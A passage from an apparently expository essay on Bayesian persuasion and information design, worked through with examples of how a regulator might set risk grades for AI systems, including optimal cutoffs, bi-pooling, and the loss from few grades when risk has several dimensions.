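which simplifies to 3s² = 1. The best cutoff is therefore 1/√3, or about 0.577, and the regulator earns 0.2212 instead of the 0.2188 that a cutoff at 0.5 would bring. The line lies above the middle because curvature grows with risk, so it is worth more to distinguish among dangerous systems than among safe ones. With three grades, the best cutoffs are about 0.42 and 0.73. The pass band is then 0.42 wide and the fail band only 0.27.

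### Where the bands should be narrowest

Lyu and colleagues call the narrowest band the *centre of scrutiny*. If the logarithms of the prior density and the curvature are both concave, as in the cubic example, the equations have only one solution, and the bands never narrow with distance from the centre in either direction. The centre tends to lie near states that are likely to occur and states where the value function bends sharply. If the prior is uniform and the curvature has a single peak, the centre is the band containing the peak or one next to it.

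The curvature often has a concrete meaning. In one example, a buyer sees a product's rating and then learns of a random extra cost before deciding whether to pay the price of 0.3. The curvature at an expected quality x is the probability density at the extra cost that would leave the buyer undecided. If costs near zero are the most likely, the bands should be narrowest around an expected quality of 0.3. By the same reasoning, the lines between grades of AI systems should be closest together at the levels of risk where most deployers hesitate, and a line between two kinds of system that everyone would reject is of little use.

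If the seller designs the rating instead, and wants only to make a sale, the expected quality at each grade is lower than under the rating that is best for the buyer. The seller gains nothing from distinguishing between excellent products that buyers would take anyway.

The lines should also move when the prior changes. If high risks become relatively more likely, every cutoff should rise, under the same conditions on the logarithms. With squared losses and two grades, the best cutoff is 0.5 under a uniform prior and 0.618 if the density of risk is 2ω. A regulator that kept the old line as systems grew more capable would put most of them in one grade. Lyu and colleagues note that the US Environmental Protection Agency already revises its fuel-economy ratings each year as the mix of cars changes.

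They also compute the best ratings for a government that wants people to drive less than they would choose to. Such a government should make the top class, for the most efficient cars, wider than the second class, because drivers respond most strongly to differences among cars that are very cheap to run. The US emissions ratings for 2023 also have a wide top class, though the agency may have had a different reason.

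### When bands are not the best rule

Suppose deployers adopt a system freely if its expected risk is at most 0.2, with restrictions if it is above 0.2 but at most 0.4, and not at all if it is higher. The regulator earns 1 for free adoption, 0.5 for restricted adoption and nothing for refusal. Risk is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

With cutoffs, the regulator can earn at most 0.40, for example by passing systems below 0.2 and giving a conditional grade up to 0.6. Passing systems then have an average risk of 0.1, although deployers would accept 0.2. The regulator can't gain by raising the pass line, because the conditional band would lose its safest systems and its average risk would exceed 0.4. To bring that average back down, the regulator would have to lower the fail line, and the loss from failing more systems would cancel the gain from passing more.

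It does better if it withholds a pass from the very safest systems and uses them to dilute the conditional pool:

| Rule | Pass | Conditional | Fail | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Safest systems held back | 0.05 to 0.35 | Below 0.05, and 0.35 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Some risky systems let through | Below 0.25, and 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.55 | Above 0.6 | 0.45 |
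| Lottery | Three quarters of those below 0.4 | All others below 0.6 | Above 0.6 | 0.45 |

Under each of the last three rules, 30% of systems pass, with an average risk of exactly 0.2, and another 30% get a conditional grade, with an average risk of exactly 0.4.

No rating rule can give the regulator an expected payoff above 0.45, even with unlimited grades. A method from *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) gives a short proof. If a convex function lies on or above the value function, its average under the prior is an upper limit on the regulator's expected payoff. The function that equals 1.5 − 2.5x for a risk x up to 0.6, and zero for higher risks, meets both requirements, and its average is 0.45.

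The last three rules are examples of *bi-pooling*. Itai Arieli and co-authors, and separately Andreas Kleiner and co-authors, showed that when the state is one-dimensional and grades are unlimited, some best rule divides the scale into intervals and, in each one, reveals the state, uses one grade or uses two. Lyu and colleagues prove that a regulator with a fixed number of grades also never needs more than two in an interval. Kleiner and colleagues find that with d kinds of risk, up to d + 1 grades may have to share a convex region.

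Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, study a wider class of rules called *laminar partitions*. In a laminar partition, the smallest intervals containing any two pools are either separate or one inside the other. The rule that holds back the safest systems is laminar, since the pass interval from 0.05 to 0.35 lies inside the conditional interval from 0 to 0.6. Candogan and Strack prove that some laminar partition is always best for the sender when each receiver has one of finitely many types of private information and all payoffs are linear in the state. With a single receiver, the number of pools that overlap in one stretch of the scale is at most the number of types plus two. The sender can therefore search over the end points of intervals instead of every possible partition.

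### Why a regulator might still insist on cutoffs

Holding back the safest systems would be hard to defend, because a developer whose system has a risk of 0.04 would get a worse grade than a competitor at 0.30 and could improve its grade by making the system more dangerous. If the regulator lets risky systems through instead, a system at 0.57 passes while one at 0.30 does not. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, cite the bank stress tests studied by Goldstein and Leitner as a case where a regulator may be unable to credibly give weaker banks higher scores.

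The lottery avoids both faults, because a safer system never has a worse chance of passing. But it treats identical systems differently. Kolotilin and colleagues explain that this conflict arises whenever every best rule uses bi-pooling of this kind. The regulator can then avoid chance or respect the order of risk, but doing both lowers its payoff.

The higher payoff also depends on knowing the deployers' standard precisely. If deployers actually required an average risk of 0.19 or lower before adopting a system freely, they would restrict every passing system under any of the three bi-pooling rules, and the regulator's payoff would fall to 0.30. The cutoffs in the table would still earn 0.40. A regulator that is unsure of the standard has a good reason to leave some slack.

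Requiring cutoffs reduces the regulator's best payoff by a ninth in this example, and it can also make grades useless. In the smooth version of the example with targets at 1/3 and 2/3, the best rule, which does not use bands, loses nothing. A cutoff at 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.0012, while announcing nothing has a loss of only 0.0008. No other set of bands does better than announcing nothing, so a regulator limited to bands should not grade.

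### Conditions for bands and convex pools

In 2019, Piotr Dworczak and Giorgio Martini found a condition under which this conflict does not arise. As Kolotilin and colleagues report it, a sender with a continuous state and unlimited grades has a best rule that respects the order of states if its value function is *affine-closed*. Any function that never goes from concave to convex and back to concave is affine-closed. This includes functions that are convex throughout, concave throughout, or switch between the two only once.

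The same test works for a fixed number of grades. Lyu and colleagues show that two grades can share an interval under a best rule only if one straight line is tangent to the value function at both expected states. If the graph rose above this line between the two points or just beside them, the regulator could gain by shifting the expected states towards the higher part. So the graph must bend down from the line at both points and dip between them, which is the shape the condition excludes. The steps in the adoption example are a jagged version of this shape.

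*Monotone persuasion* (Mensch, 2021) gives a condition that is easier to check when receivers have only two actions. Bands are best if the sender's payoff is supermodular in the action and the state, and the receiver's payoff has a similar property. For a deployer that can only adopt or decline, the regulator's gain from adoption must never be smaller for a safer system. Most regulators would presumably meet this condition, and a single pass mark is then enough. If receivers have a continuum of actions, Mensch needs a further condition, because a change in beliefs also changes the action they choose.

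For several kinds of risk, Dworczak and Kolotilin give a necessary and sufficient condition for a set of convex pools to be best when grades are unlimited. The condition uses the planes tangent to the value function at each pool's average. Each pool must lie where its own plane is the highest, and the surface formed by the highest plane at every state must never fall below the value function. The two-grade rule for x³ fails this test because its tangent lines lie below the curve except at the two points where they touch it. Although 0.577 is the best place for a single line between grades, adding a second would raise the regulator's payoff from 0.221 to 0.238.

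## The case that a few grades are enough

A regulator that turns hundreds of measurements into three grades discards nearly all the information it collected. The loss matters only if that information would have changed someone's decision. The case for using few grades is that the information often would not have changed deployers' decisions, or would have changed them only slightly.

### One grade for each decision

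Suppose a deployer releases a system as it is if its expected risk is at most 0.2, releases it with safeguards if the expected risk is above 0.2 but at most 0.5, and otherwise doesn't release it. Risk is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the regulator sorts systems into ten equal bands, with expected risks of 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. The deployer releases systems in the two lowest bands as they are, adds safeguards in the next three, and doesn't release those in the other five. If the regulator merges the bands that lead to the same decision, it has three grades, with expected risks of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.75, and the deployer still makes the same decision about every system.

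Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that such a merger never changes the outcome. Let action a be the deployer's best choice after grade j and also after grade l, and let p_j and p_l be the probabilities of the two grades. Write d(ω) for the deployer's gain from choosing a instead of some other action b when the state is ω. After the merged grade, its expected gain is

$$E[d(\omega)\mid j\text{ or }l]=\frac{p_j\,E[d(\omega)\mid j]+p_l\,E[d(\omega)\mid l]}{p_j+p_l}.$$

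Neither expectation on the right is negative, so a is still the best choice. Every system that had either grade still leads to action a, so the regulator's and the deployer's payoffs don't change. The regulator can repeat this step until it has at most one grade for each action.

This is consistent with the partition theorem. If the prior is atomless, the regulator can merge grades and then replace any remaining lottery with a finer split. So if the deployer has three choices, some partition into three pools gives the regulator as high a payoff as any rule with any number of grades, and the coarseness loss is zero.

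The proof assumes that the deployer judges each action by its expected payoff. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) points out that recommending actions can fail when the receiver's objective is not linear in its beliefs. The limit on the number of grades is then the number of states, which doesn't help if risk is continuous. For example, a deployer might be able to prepare for a known risk of any size but not for an uncertain one, so it releases a system only if the standard deviation of its risk is below 0.1. It would release systems graded "0 to 0.3" or "0.3 to 0.6", because the standard deviation within each band is about 0.087. If the regulator merged the two grades, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.173 and the deployer would release none of these systems.

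Merging grades can also do harm if the deployer learns more after seeing the grade. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this by averaging the sender's payoff over whatever the receiver may find out. In the ten-band example, the deployer releases both a system with an expected risk of 0.05 and one with an expected risk of 0.15. But if its own test then gave a warning that doubled the expected risk, it would still release the first system and would add safeguards to the second. If both had the same grade, the deployer could not tell which one needed the safeguards.

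### Deployers with different cutoffs

The limit of one grade per action also assumes a single deployer, whereas a public grade reaches many. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) considers a sender who makes one announcement to n receivers, each with two actions. The regulator can then merge two grades only if each deployer responds to both in the same way. Ten deployers that each either adopt or decline can respond in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

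Most of these combinations cannot occur if all deployers look at the same expected risk and differ only in their cutoffs. A deployer with a cutoff of 0.4 adopts every system that a deployer with a cutoff of 0.2 adopts. Ten cutoffs divide the scale into 11 intervals, and no deployer's decision changes within an interval. A regulator therefore needs at most n + 1 grades for n deployers. Xu relates the number of combinations to the geometric problem of counting the regions that n flat boundaries can cut a space into. If deployers weighed two kinds of risk differently, ten of them could need 56 grades, because ten straight lines can cut a plane into 56 regions.

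Private information raises the limit further. A proof in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) counts every plan that assigns an action to each possible type of each receiver. Two deployers, each with three actions and two private types, have 81 joint plans.

A third grade can help the regulator even when there are only two deployers. For example, one deployer might have a cutoff of 0.2 and the other a cutoff of 0.4, with the regulator earning 0.5 for each adoption. The payoffs are then the same as in the earlier example of free and restricted adoption, where the regulator earned at most 0.45 with three grades. With two grades, it earns at most 0.40, by passing either every system below 0.4, which both deployers adopt, or every system below 0.8, which only the less cautious one adopts.

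The regulator does not always need all n + 1 grades. *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) models two types of receiver, one harder to persuade than the other. A public signal can convince both types, only the easier one, or neither. The sender gains nothing unless the harder type is convinced, so it only needs to persuade that type, and two grades are enough.

A regulator could also avoid the problem by privately telling each deployer whether a system meets that deployer's own cutoff. Xu says senders often cannot do this because there may be too many receivers, the receivers may share what they are told, and telling them different things may seem unfair.

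A regulator can also need far fewer grades to lose little than to lose nothing. Suppose nine deployers have cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A deployer that adopts a system gains its cutoff minus the system's risk, and the regulator wants to maximize the total gain. Ten grades, with a line at every cutoff, give an average total gain of 1.425 per system, compared with 1.0 without grades. Two grades, with a line at 0.5, give 1.325, which is 76% of the possible improvement. Three grades, with lines at 0.3 and 0.65, give 1.38, or 89%.

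With more and more deployers whose cutoffs are spread evenly, the average gain per deployer at an expected risk of x approaches

$$\int_x^1 (t-x)\,dt=\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}.$$

This function is smooth, although each deployer still makes a yes-or-no decision. The random extra cost in Lyu and colleagues' buyer example smooths the value function in the same way. A regulator with many different deployers therefore faces much the same problem as one with a single deployer that adjusts its safeguards continuously. Any finite number of grades then leaves some loss, so the case for a few grades depends on how quickly the loss shrinks as the regulator adds more.

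### The loss on a single scale

On a single scale, it shrinks fast. Let risk be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the squared difference between a system's risk and the expected risk for its grade. Risk within a band of width w has a variance of w²/12, and a share w of systems fall in that band. Bands of widths w₁, …, w_K therefore have an average loss of

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^3 .$$

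The band widths must add up to 1 and the cube is convex, so the sum of the cubed widths is smallest when all the bands are equally wide. The loss is then 1/(12K²). With one grade it is 1/12, the variance of the prior, so K grades remove a fraction 1 − 1/K² of that variance.

| Grades | Average squared error | Uncertainty removed | Added by the last grade (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0% | – |
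| 2 | 0.0208 | 75% | 75 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 88.9% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 93.75% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 96% | 2.25 |

The uniform distribution is a favourable case. If risk followed a normal distribution, two grades would remove 64% of the variance and three would remove 81%.

However, one guarantee holds for every distribution. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, Bergemann, Shen and colleagues study a seller that can offer only n different quantities of a good to buyers who value it differently. Under their assumptions about value and cost, each buyer should ideally receive a quantity equal to his valuation, and any difference between the two reduces total welfare by half its square. Choosing n quantities is then the same problem as choosing n grades. The welfare loss is 1/(24n²) if valuations are uniform and at most 1/(8n²) for any distribution between 0 and 1. They prove the second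 figure by cutting the scale into n equal bands, since the variance within a band of width 1/n cannot exceed 1/(4n²). With three grades, a regulator can therefore always keep the average squared error at or below 1/36, or about 0.028.

The loss also falls at the rate of 1/n² when the seller maximises profit instead of total welfare. With uniform valuations, a seller that offers a single quantity earns 89% of the profit from an unlimited menu, and one that offers three quantities earns 98%. Wong (2014), in *The choice of the number of varieties*, shows that for a wider class of such menus, each further option adds less than the one before. The gain from adding an option to a menu of n options is at most of order 1/n³.

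The same rate holds when the loss is not a square. If a regulator shares the deployers' aims and the curvature of its value function never exceeds M, K equal bands keep the coarseness loss below M/(8K²), because within each band the value function rises above its tangent line by at most M/2 times the squared distance from the point of tangency. For the function x³ in the previous section, M is 6, so the bound for three grades is 0.083, while the actual loss with the best cutoffs is about 0.012.

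The bound is of little use if M is very large. If a small difference in risk near the top of the scale separates an accident from a catastrophe, the curvature there may be so great that three grades lose a lot, even though they remove most of the variance. The regulator can put its narrowest bands in that region, but the others must then be wider. The argument also depends on risk lying on one scale, since with several kinds of risk the loss shrinks more slowly as grades are added.

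### What one more grade can add

Aybas and Turkel look for a limit that holds for every kind of payoff, including those that jump. They adapt the concave function that gave the prosecutor's best payoff with unlimited grades. With only K grades, the sender can produce at most K different beliefs, which must still average to the prior, so its best payoff is

$$V(K)=\max\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i\,v(\mu_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i\,\mu_i=\mu_0,$$

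where v is the value function, μ₀ is the prior, μ_i is the belief after grade i and τ_i is the probability of that grade. Aybas and Turkel call this *k-concavification*.

With three possible states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Two grades produce two beliefs, which must lie on a straight line through the prior, on opposite sides of it. The sender can solve a two-state problem along each such line and choose the best line. A third grade lets the sender use the whole triangle. In general, K grades confine beliefs to a flat slice with K − 1 dimensions, and the sender gets a lower payoff if the most valuable beliefs do not all lie in one slice through the prior.

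To limit the value of another grade, Aybas and Turkel first add a constant to the sender's payoff so that the lowest value it takes at any belief is zero. They then take the best rule with K + 1 grades, arrange the grades in a circle and merge one pair of neighbours. There are K + 1 ways to do this, and each leaves K grades. Any given grade is part of the merged pair in two of these rules and keeps its old payoff in the other K − 1. The merged pair never earns less than zero, so the average payoff of the K + 1 rules is at least (K − 1)/(K + 1) times V(K + 1). The best K-grade rule does at least as well as this average, and therefore

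$$V(K+1)-V(K)\le\frac{2}{K-1}\,V(K).$$

V(K) in the bound is the regulator's best payoff with K grades minus its lowest possible payoff, which matters when the lowest payoff is not zero. Suppose the regulator's payoff is 100 at the worst possible belief and 110 with its best three-grade rule. Then V(3) is 10, and since 2/(K − 1) equals 1 when K is 3, a fourth grade can add at most another 10.

This guarantee is weak for a regulator with three grades, since a fourth could still double the value of its rule. In the example with uniform risk and squared error, a fourth grade raises the share of uncertainty removed from 88.9% to 93.75%, an increase of only 5.5%. The bound tightens as the number of grades grows. A sixth grade can add at most 50%, and a twelfth at most 20%. But the bound alone guarantees a regulator with three grades only 30% of the value it would get from five, and less than 7%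 of the value from ten.

The bound limits the percentage gain from each extra grade, and this limit falls as the number of grades, K, rises. Absolute gains can still grow, because the bound allows payoffs proportional to K(K − 1), such as 1, 3, 6 and 10 for two to five grades, where the gains are 2, 3 and 4. The much stronger result that absolute gains diminish holds for Wong's menus, where buyers differ along a single scale.

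### A fourth grade that doubles the value

Aybas and Turkel use what they call *belief-threshold games* to show that the bound is exact. In these games, a receiver has a safe default action and several risky actions, each suited to one state. The receiver takes a risky action only if it assigns the matching state a probability of at least T. The sender earns 1 for any risky action and nothing for the default.

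Suppose every AI system has exactly one of five serious weaknesses, each equally likely, and a deployer can install a different safeguard against each. The deployer installs a safeguard and releases the system only if it is at least 80% sure which weakness the system has. The regulator wants as many releases as possible.

With four grades, the regulator can get every system released. Each grade names a different weakness and goes to all the systems that have it, which are 20% of the total. The regulator divides the remaining 20%, which have the fifth weakness, equally among the four grades. Each grade then covers 25% of systems, and exactly 80% of those (20/25) have the weakness it names.

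With three grades, only half of the systems can be released. Three named weaknesses account for 60% of systems, so at 80% accuracy, grades naming them can cover at most 60/0.8 = 75% of systems. The remaining systems also need a grade, so one of the three must be a residual grade, after which the deployer releases nothing. The other two grades can name weaknesses, and each covers 25% of systems. A fourth grade makes the residual grade unnecessary, so four grades can name weaknesses instead of two.

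For the general case, let S_K be the total prior probability of the K most likely states. Aybas and Turkel prove that V(K) = 1 if S_K is at least T, and V(K) = S_{K−1}/T otherwise. The table applies this formula to different levels of certainty the deployer might require. In the last row, the five weaknesses have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

| Weaknesses and required certainty | 1 grade | 2 grades | 3 grades | 4 grades | 5 grades |
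|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely, 60% | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equally likely, 80% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Equally likely, 90% | 0% | 22% | 44% | 67% | 100% |
| Unequal, 80% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three grades are enough if the deployer is easily satisfied or if a few weaknesses account for most systems. Otherwise, the fourth grade can add anything from a modest amount to as much as the first three combined. Before full release becomes possible, each new grade identifies a less common weakness than the last, so it never adds more than the one before. The grade that makes full release possible can add more than the one before it, and any grade after that adds nothing.

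This jump matters when grades are burdensome to define, explain and monitor. Suppose that, in the second row, getting every system released is worth 1 to the regulator, and each grade after the first subtracts 0.3. The second grade adds only 0.25, so a regulator that considered one grade at a time would stop at a single grade. Three grades would be even worse than two, with a gain of 0.5 and a deduction of 0.6. But four grades would be better than one, with a gain of 1 and a deduction of 0.9. Aybas and Turkel therefore advise comparing the best choice below the jump with the number of grades at which the jump occurs.

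These weaknesses do not lie on a single scale, so the example does not contradict the fast decline in squared error, but it does limit what a regulator can conclude from that decline. Even if three grades describe the overall level of risk well, a deployer may not be able to tell from them which safeguard to install.

Banks face a similar choice when they rate borrowers. Aybas and Turkel cite William Treacy and Mark Carey's 1998 survey of the fifty largest US banks, which used between two and the low twenties of internal grades, with a median of five for loans that passed. Current US rules require banks under the advanced capital framework to have at least seven grades for corporate and similar borrowers that have not defaulted. A bank can adjust a loan's interest rate and size as well as approve or reject it, so it has more use for fine distinctions than a deployer with three choices.

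## The case that a few grades lose too much when risk has many dimensions

A regulator can describe one kind of risk well with three grades. If AI systems carry five kinds, the same three grades have to cover all of them, and any grade the regulator uses to separate high cyber risk from low is unavailable for biological risk. The loss from using few grades is therefore much larger, and it shrinks much more slowly as the regulator adds grades.

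### How fast the required number grows

Bergemann, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-dimensional Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, extend the earlier problem of a seller with a short menu to buyers who want different amounts of d goods. If the seller can offer only M bundles, the welfare loss under the best menu falls in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{M^{2/d}}.$$

Bergemann, Yeh and Zhang (2021), in *Nonlinear Pricing with Finite Information*, confirm that the loss from using only M categories is of order 1/M^(2/d), where d is the number of goods. With one good, this is 1/M².

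Cutting a cube into smaller cubes shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose d risks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the regulator divides each into m equal bands. The regulator then has M = mᵈ grades, one for each combination of bands. The average squared error is 1/(12m²) for each risk, so the total is d/(12m²), or d/(12M^(2/d)). To cut this error to a quarter, the regulator must halve the width of every band. That takes twice as many grades with one risk, 32 times with five and 1,024 times with ten.

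| Kinds of risk | Grades to remove 75% of uncertainty | Grades to remove 88.9% | Grades to remove 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

Pools of a different shape would help only a little. For a given volume, a ball has the smallest average squared distance from its centre, which limits how much uncertainty a given number of pools can remove. With five risks, a regulator needs at least 178 grades to remove 88.9% of the uncertainty, compared with 243 if it uses cubes.

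### Three grades for five risks

The table has no entry for three grades and five risks because a regulator that puts each risk into at least two bands needs at least 32 grades. A regulator with only three grades has to choose what information about the risks to leave out.

Suppose a deployer has a separate safeguard against each of the five risks and sets each one to the expected level of that risk. The regulator and the deployer both lose the sum of the five squared errors. Without grades the loss is 5/12, or about 0.417, and each risk contributes a fifth of it.

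The regulator could divide cyber risk into three equal bands and ignore the other four risks. This removes 88.9% of the uncertainty about cyber risk, but only 17.8% of the total uncertainty across all five risks.

The regulator does better to spread its grades over two risks. Splitting cyber risk at 0.5 removes three quarters of one fifth, or 15%. The regulator can use its third grade to split the systems with high cyber risk according to whether their biological risk is above 0.5. This removes another three quarters of one fifth, but only for half of the systems, so it adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of 22.5%. Ideally, each line would run halfway between the averages of the pools on either side, and tilting the lines until they do raises the total to about 24%.

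No other rule with three grades can remove more than 40%. The average risks for the three grades are three points, which always lie in a plane. The deployer learns nothing from the grades about differences at right angles to that plane, which span three of the five dimensions. Aybas and Turkel's result that K grades confine beliefs to a slice with K − 1 dimensions holds for the same reason.

These figures assume that the risks are independent. Bergemann, Shen and colleagues point out that a seller can significantly reduce its loss by dividing all the dimensions jointly to exploit their correlation. If the five risks are normally distributed with equal variances, and every pair has correlation ρ, three bands on their average remove about 0.81 × (1 + 4ρ)/5 of the total variance. This is 16% with no correlation, 49% with a correlation of 0.5 and 68% with a correlation of 0.8. A few grades may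 therefore describe AI systems fairly well if general capability drives all their risks up together, but they fail when systems with similar overall capability are dangerous in different ways.

### One grade or a profile

A regulator that tests for five risks can report the results in at least three ways. It can grade the average, grade the highest, or publish a profile with a separate grade for each risk. The comparison below assumes independent uniform risks and the same deployer.

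| What the regulator grades | Possible announcements | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| The highest risk, in three bands | 3 | 7.3% |
| The average risk, in three bands | 3 | 16.4% |
| Cyber risk alone, in three bands | 3 | 17.8% |
| Each risk, in two bands | 32 | 75% |
| Each risk, in three bands | 243 | 88.9% |

More bands would hardly improve the results in the first two rows. Publishing the exact average would remove 20% of the uncertainty, and publishing the exact highest risk would remove 8.6%. Most of the loss comes from combining five numbers into one, so reporting the combined number more precisely can't recover it.

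The comparison changes if the deployer makes a single decision. Suppose a system has two independent risks, each uniform between 0 and 1, and is acceptable only if both are below 0.8. The deployer gains 1 by releasing an acceptable system, loses 1 by releasing an unacceptable one and gets nothing if it doesn't release. Since 64% of systems are acceptable, releasing all of them earns 0.28 on average. If the regulator grades systems by the higher of their two risks, with a cutoff at 0.8, the deployer makes no mistakes and earns 0.64. If the regulator grades them by the average, the best cutoff is 0.6, and the deployer earns only 0.44 because it releases some unacceptable systems with one extreme risk and rejects some acceptable ones with two moderate risks.

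The ranking reverses if the two risks add up, so that a system is acceptable when their average is below 0.6. A grade on the average then earns the deployer 0.68, while the best grade on the higher risk earns 0.48. A regulator therefore has to know how the risks combine to cause harm before it publishes a single grade. It can publish a profile without knowing this, because deployers can combine the separate grades themselves.

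A profile is also less of a burden than a single scale with as many grades. The theory counts every possible announcement as a grade, so five risks with three bands each make 243 grades, but the regulator has to define only ten cutoffs, two for each risk, and deployers have to learn only three labels. The rate result is thus a strong argument against using a single three-way label for several independent risks, but a much weaker one against using three labels for each risk.

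### When the number of grades is unlimited

Even with unlimited grades, a regulator might not want to reveal every risk separately. Malamud and Schrimpf let the number of grades go to infinity and ask which dimensions of the state the best rule still conceals. They show that as the number of grades grows, the best partitions converge to a best rule for the unlimited problem.

In the main case, receivers act on the expected state a, and the sender's payoff W(a) depends only on those actions. The best rule assigns each state a message, and the set of messages it uses is the *optimal information manifold*. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions. The manifold is the whole state space if the rule reveals everything and a single point if it reveals nothing.

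Its dimension depends on how W curves. W may curve upwards along some directions, so that the sender gains on average when receivers' expectations spread out. Malamud and Schrimpf call the sender risk-loving in those directions. Where W curves downwards, the sender prefers expectations to stay together. One can count these directions from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of W. Each positive eigenvalue corresponds to one independent direction of upward curvature, and each negative eigenvalue to one of downward curvature.

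Malamud and Schrimpf say in summary that the manifold has as many dimensions as there are positive eigenvalues. Their formal theorem gives an upper limit, which also counts eigenvalues of zero. The pools take up the remaining dimensions. With five kinds of risk and two positive eigenvalues, for example, each pool has at most three dimensions, so it has no volume in the five-dimensional space and the probability that a system falls into it is zero. A pool can have positive probability only if W does not curve upwards in any direction at the pool's average.

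When risk has several dimensions, the regulator can conceal a great deal and still use infinitely many grades, whereas pooling on a single scale always means giving one grade to a whole band.

### The cost of moving a state to a message

Malamud and Schrimpf describe the best rule as a transport problem. In the classic version of that problem, which goes back to Gaspard Monge, a planner ships ore from mines to factories at the lowest total cost. Here the mines are the states and the factories are the messages, and the sender also chooses where to put the factories. The cost of moving state b to message a is

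$$c(a,b)=W(b)-W(a)+\nabla W(a)\cdot(a-b).$$

This is the sender's payoff from revealing b, minus the height at b of the plane tangent to W at a. The grade whose tangent plane is highest at a system's state therefore minimizes this difference, so the rule for a fixed number of grades also holds when the number is unlimited.

Mathematicians call the expression a *Bregman divergence*. If W is the sum of the squared actions, it equals the ordinary squared distance between a and b. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that the best rule sends every state to the message on the manifold with the lowest divergence, an operation called a *Bregman projection*. This is like moving each point to the nearest part of a curve, except that the divergence can be negative, which means the sender prefers to conceal the exact state.

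They also give a test for whether a proposed manifold is optimal. Every state, and every average of states, must have at least one message that it can reach at zero or negative cost. The rule is then optimal if it sends each state to its lowest-cost message and each message equals the average of the states sent to it.

### Two risks and one curve

The earlier example in which the regulator's payoff is the product of two safeguards, W = a₁a₂, is simple enough to work through. The payoff can also be written as

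$$a_1a_2=\tfrac14(a_1+a_2)^2-\tfrac14(a_1-a_2)^2.$$

The regulator's payoff curves upwards in the sum of the two expected risks and downwards in their difference. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and because only one is positive, the pairs of expected risks that an optimal rating system produces lie on a curve. Dworczak and Kolotilin describe the regulator's problem as revealing as much as possible about the sum and as little as possible about the difference.

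The cost formula simplifies to

$$c(a,b)=(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2).$$

The cost of moving one message on the curve to another cannot be negative, because if it were, the regulator would gain by merging the two. The curve must therefore rise, meaning that a message that implies a higher expected cyber risk than another cannot imply a lower expected biological risk.

Merging two messages can raise or lower the regulator's payoff. If the regulator sends (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) equally often, it earns 0.16 each time, and merging them into (0.5, 0.5) raises the payoff to 0.25. But if it sends (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) equally often, it earns 0.34 on average, and merging them lowers the payoff to 0.25.

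When both risks are independent and uniform, the curve is the diagonal where they are equal. Moving a state b to the point (t, t) on the diagonal costs (t − b₁)(t − b₂). This cost is lowest when t is the average of b₁ and b₂, where it equals −(b₁ − b₂)²/4, which is never positive. A system with risks of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore gets the message (0.5, 0.5), which gives the regulator a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it revealed the two risks. Each pool is a line segment of systems whose risks have the same sum, so the best rule is a precise overall grade.

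Dworczak and Kolotilin show that it is still best to publish the sum whenever the prior is symmetric between the two risks. If the prior is not symmetric, the curve may bend. Under suitable conditions, the pools are still downward-sloping line segments, and where the curve has slope s, the segment through it has slope −s. Deployers then learn a weighted sum of the risks, with weights that can change along the curve.

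This example also shows that a few grades can be enough when only one direction matters. Revealing everything and revealing nothing both earn 0.25, while revealing the exact sum earns 0.292. Three grades on the sum earn 0.285, which is 84% of the possible gain. Although there are two risks, the remaining loss falls at the one-dimensional rate of 1/K², where K is the number of grades.

### How many directions matter

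At the other extreme, the regulator with five matched safeguards has a payoff that curves upwards in all five directions, so it would like to reveal every risk. Its coarseness loss shrinks slowly as grades are added, at the rate for five dimensions. So whether a regulator should publish an overall grade or a profile depends on the shape of its payoff, and only indirectly on how many risks it can measure.

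Malamud and Schrimpf give an example in which the result is determined by how receivers respond. A seller has N types of customer, each with its own value for the product, and the profit from a sale also varies, so the state has N + 1 dimensions. Each type is more likely to buy when its expected value for the product is higher.

- If this chance rises ever more steeply for every type, the best rule reveals N dimensions and compresses only one.
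- If it rises ever less steeply for every type, the best rule reveals a single dimension, however many types there are.

Malamud and Schrimpf find that when there are many types of customer and responses are convex, a seller may do best to reveal nearly everything. Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal had expected that having several types of customer would give a seller an additional reason to hide information. For a regulator whose deployers each worry about a different risk, the number of deployers therefore doesn't by itself determine how detailed the grades should be.

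Malamud and Schrimpf prove that when W is quadratic and the prior is elliptical (a family that includes the normal distribution), the best rule is to publish just one weighted sum of the risks for each direction in which W curves upward. Wataru Tamura had already shown this for the normal distribution in a 2018 paper.

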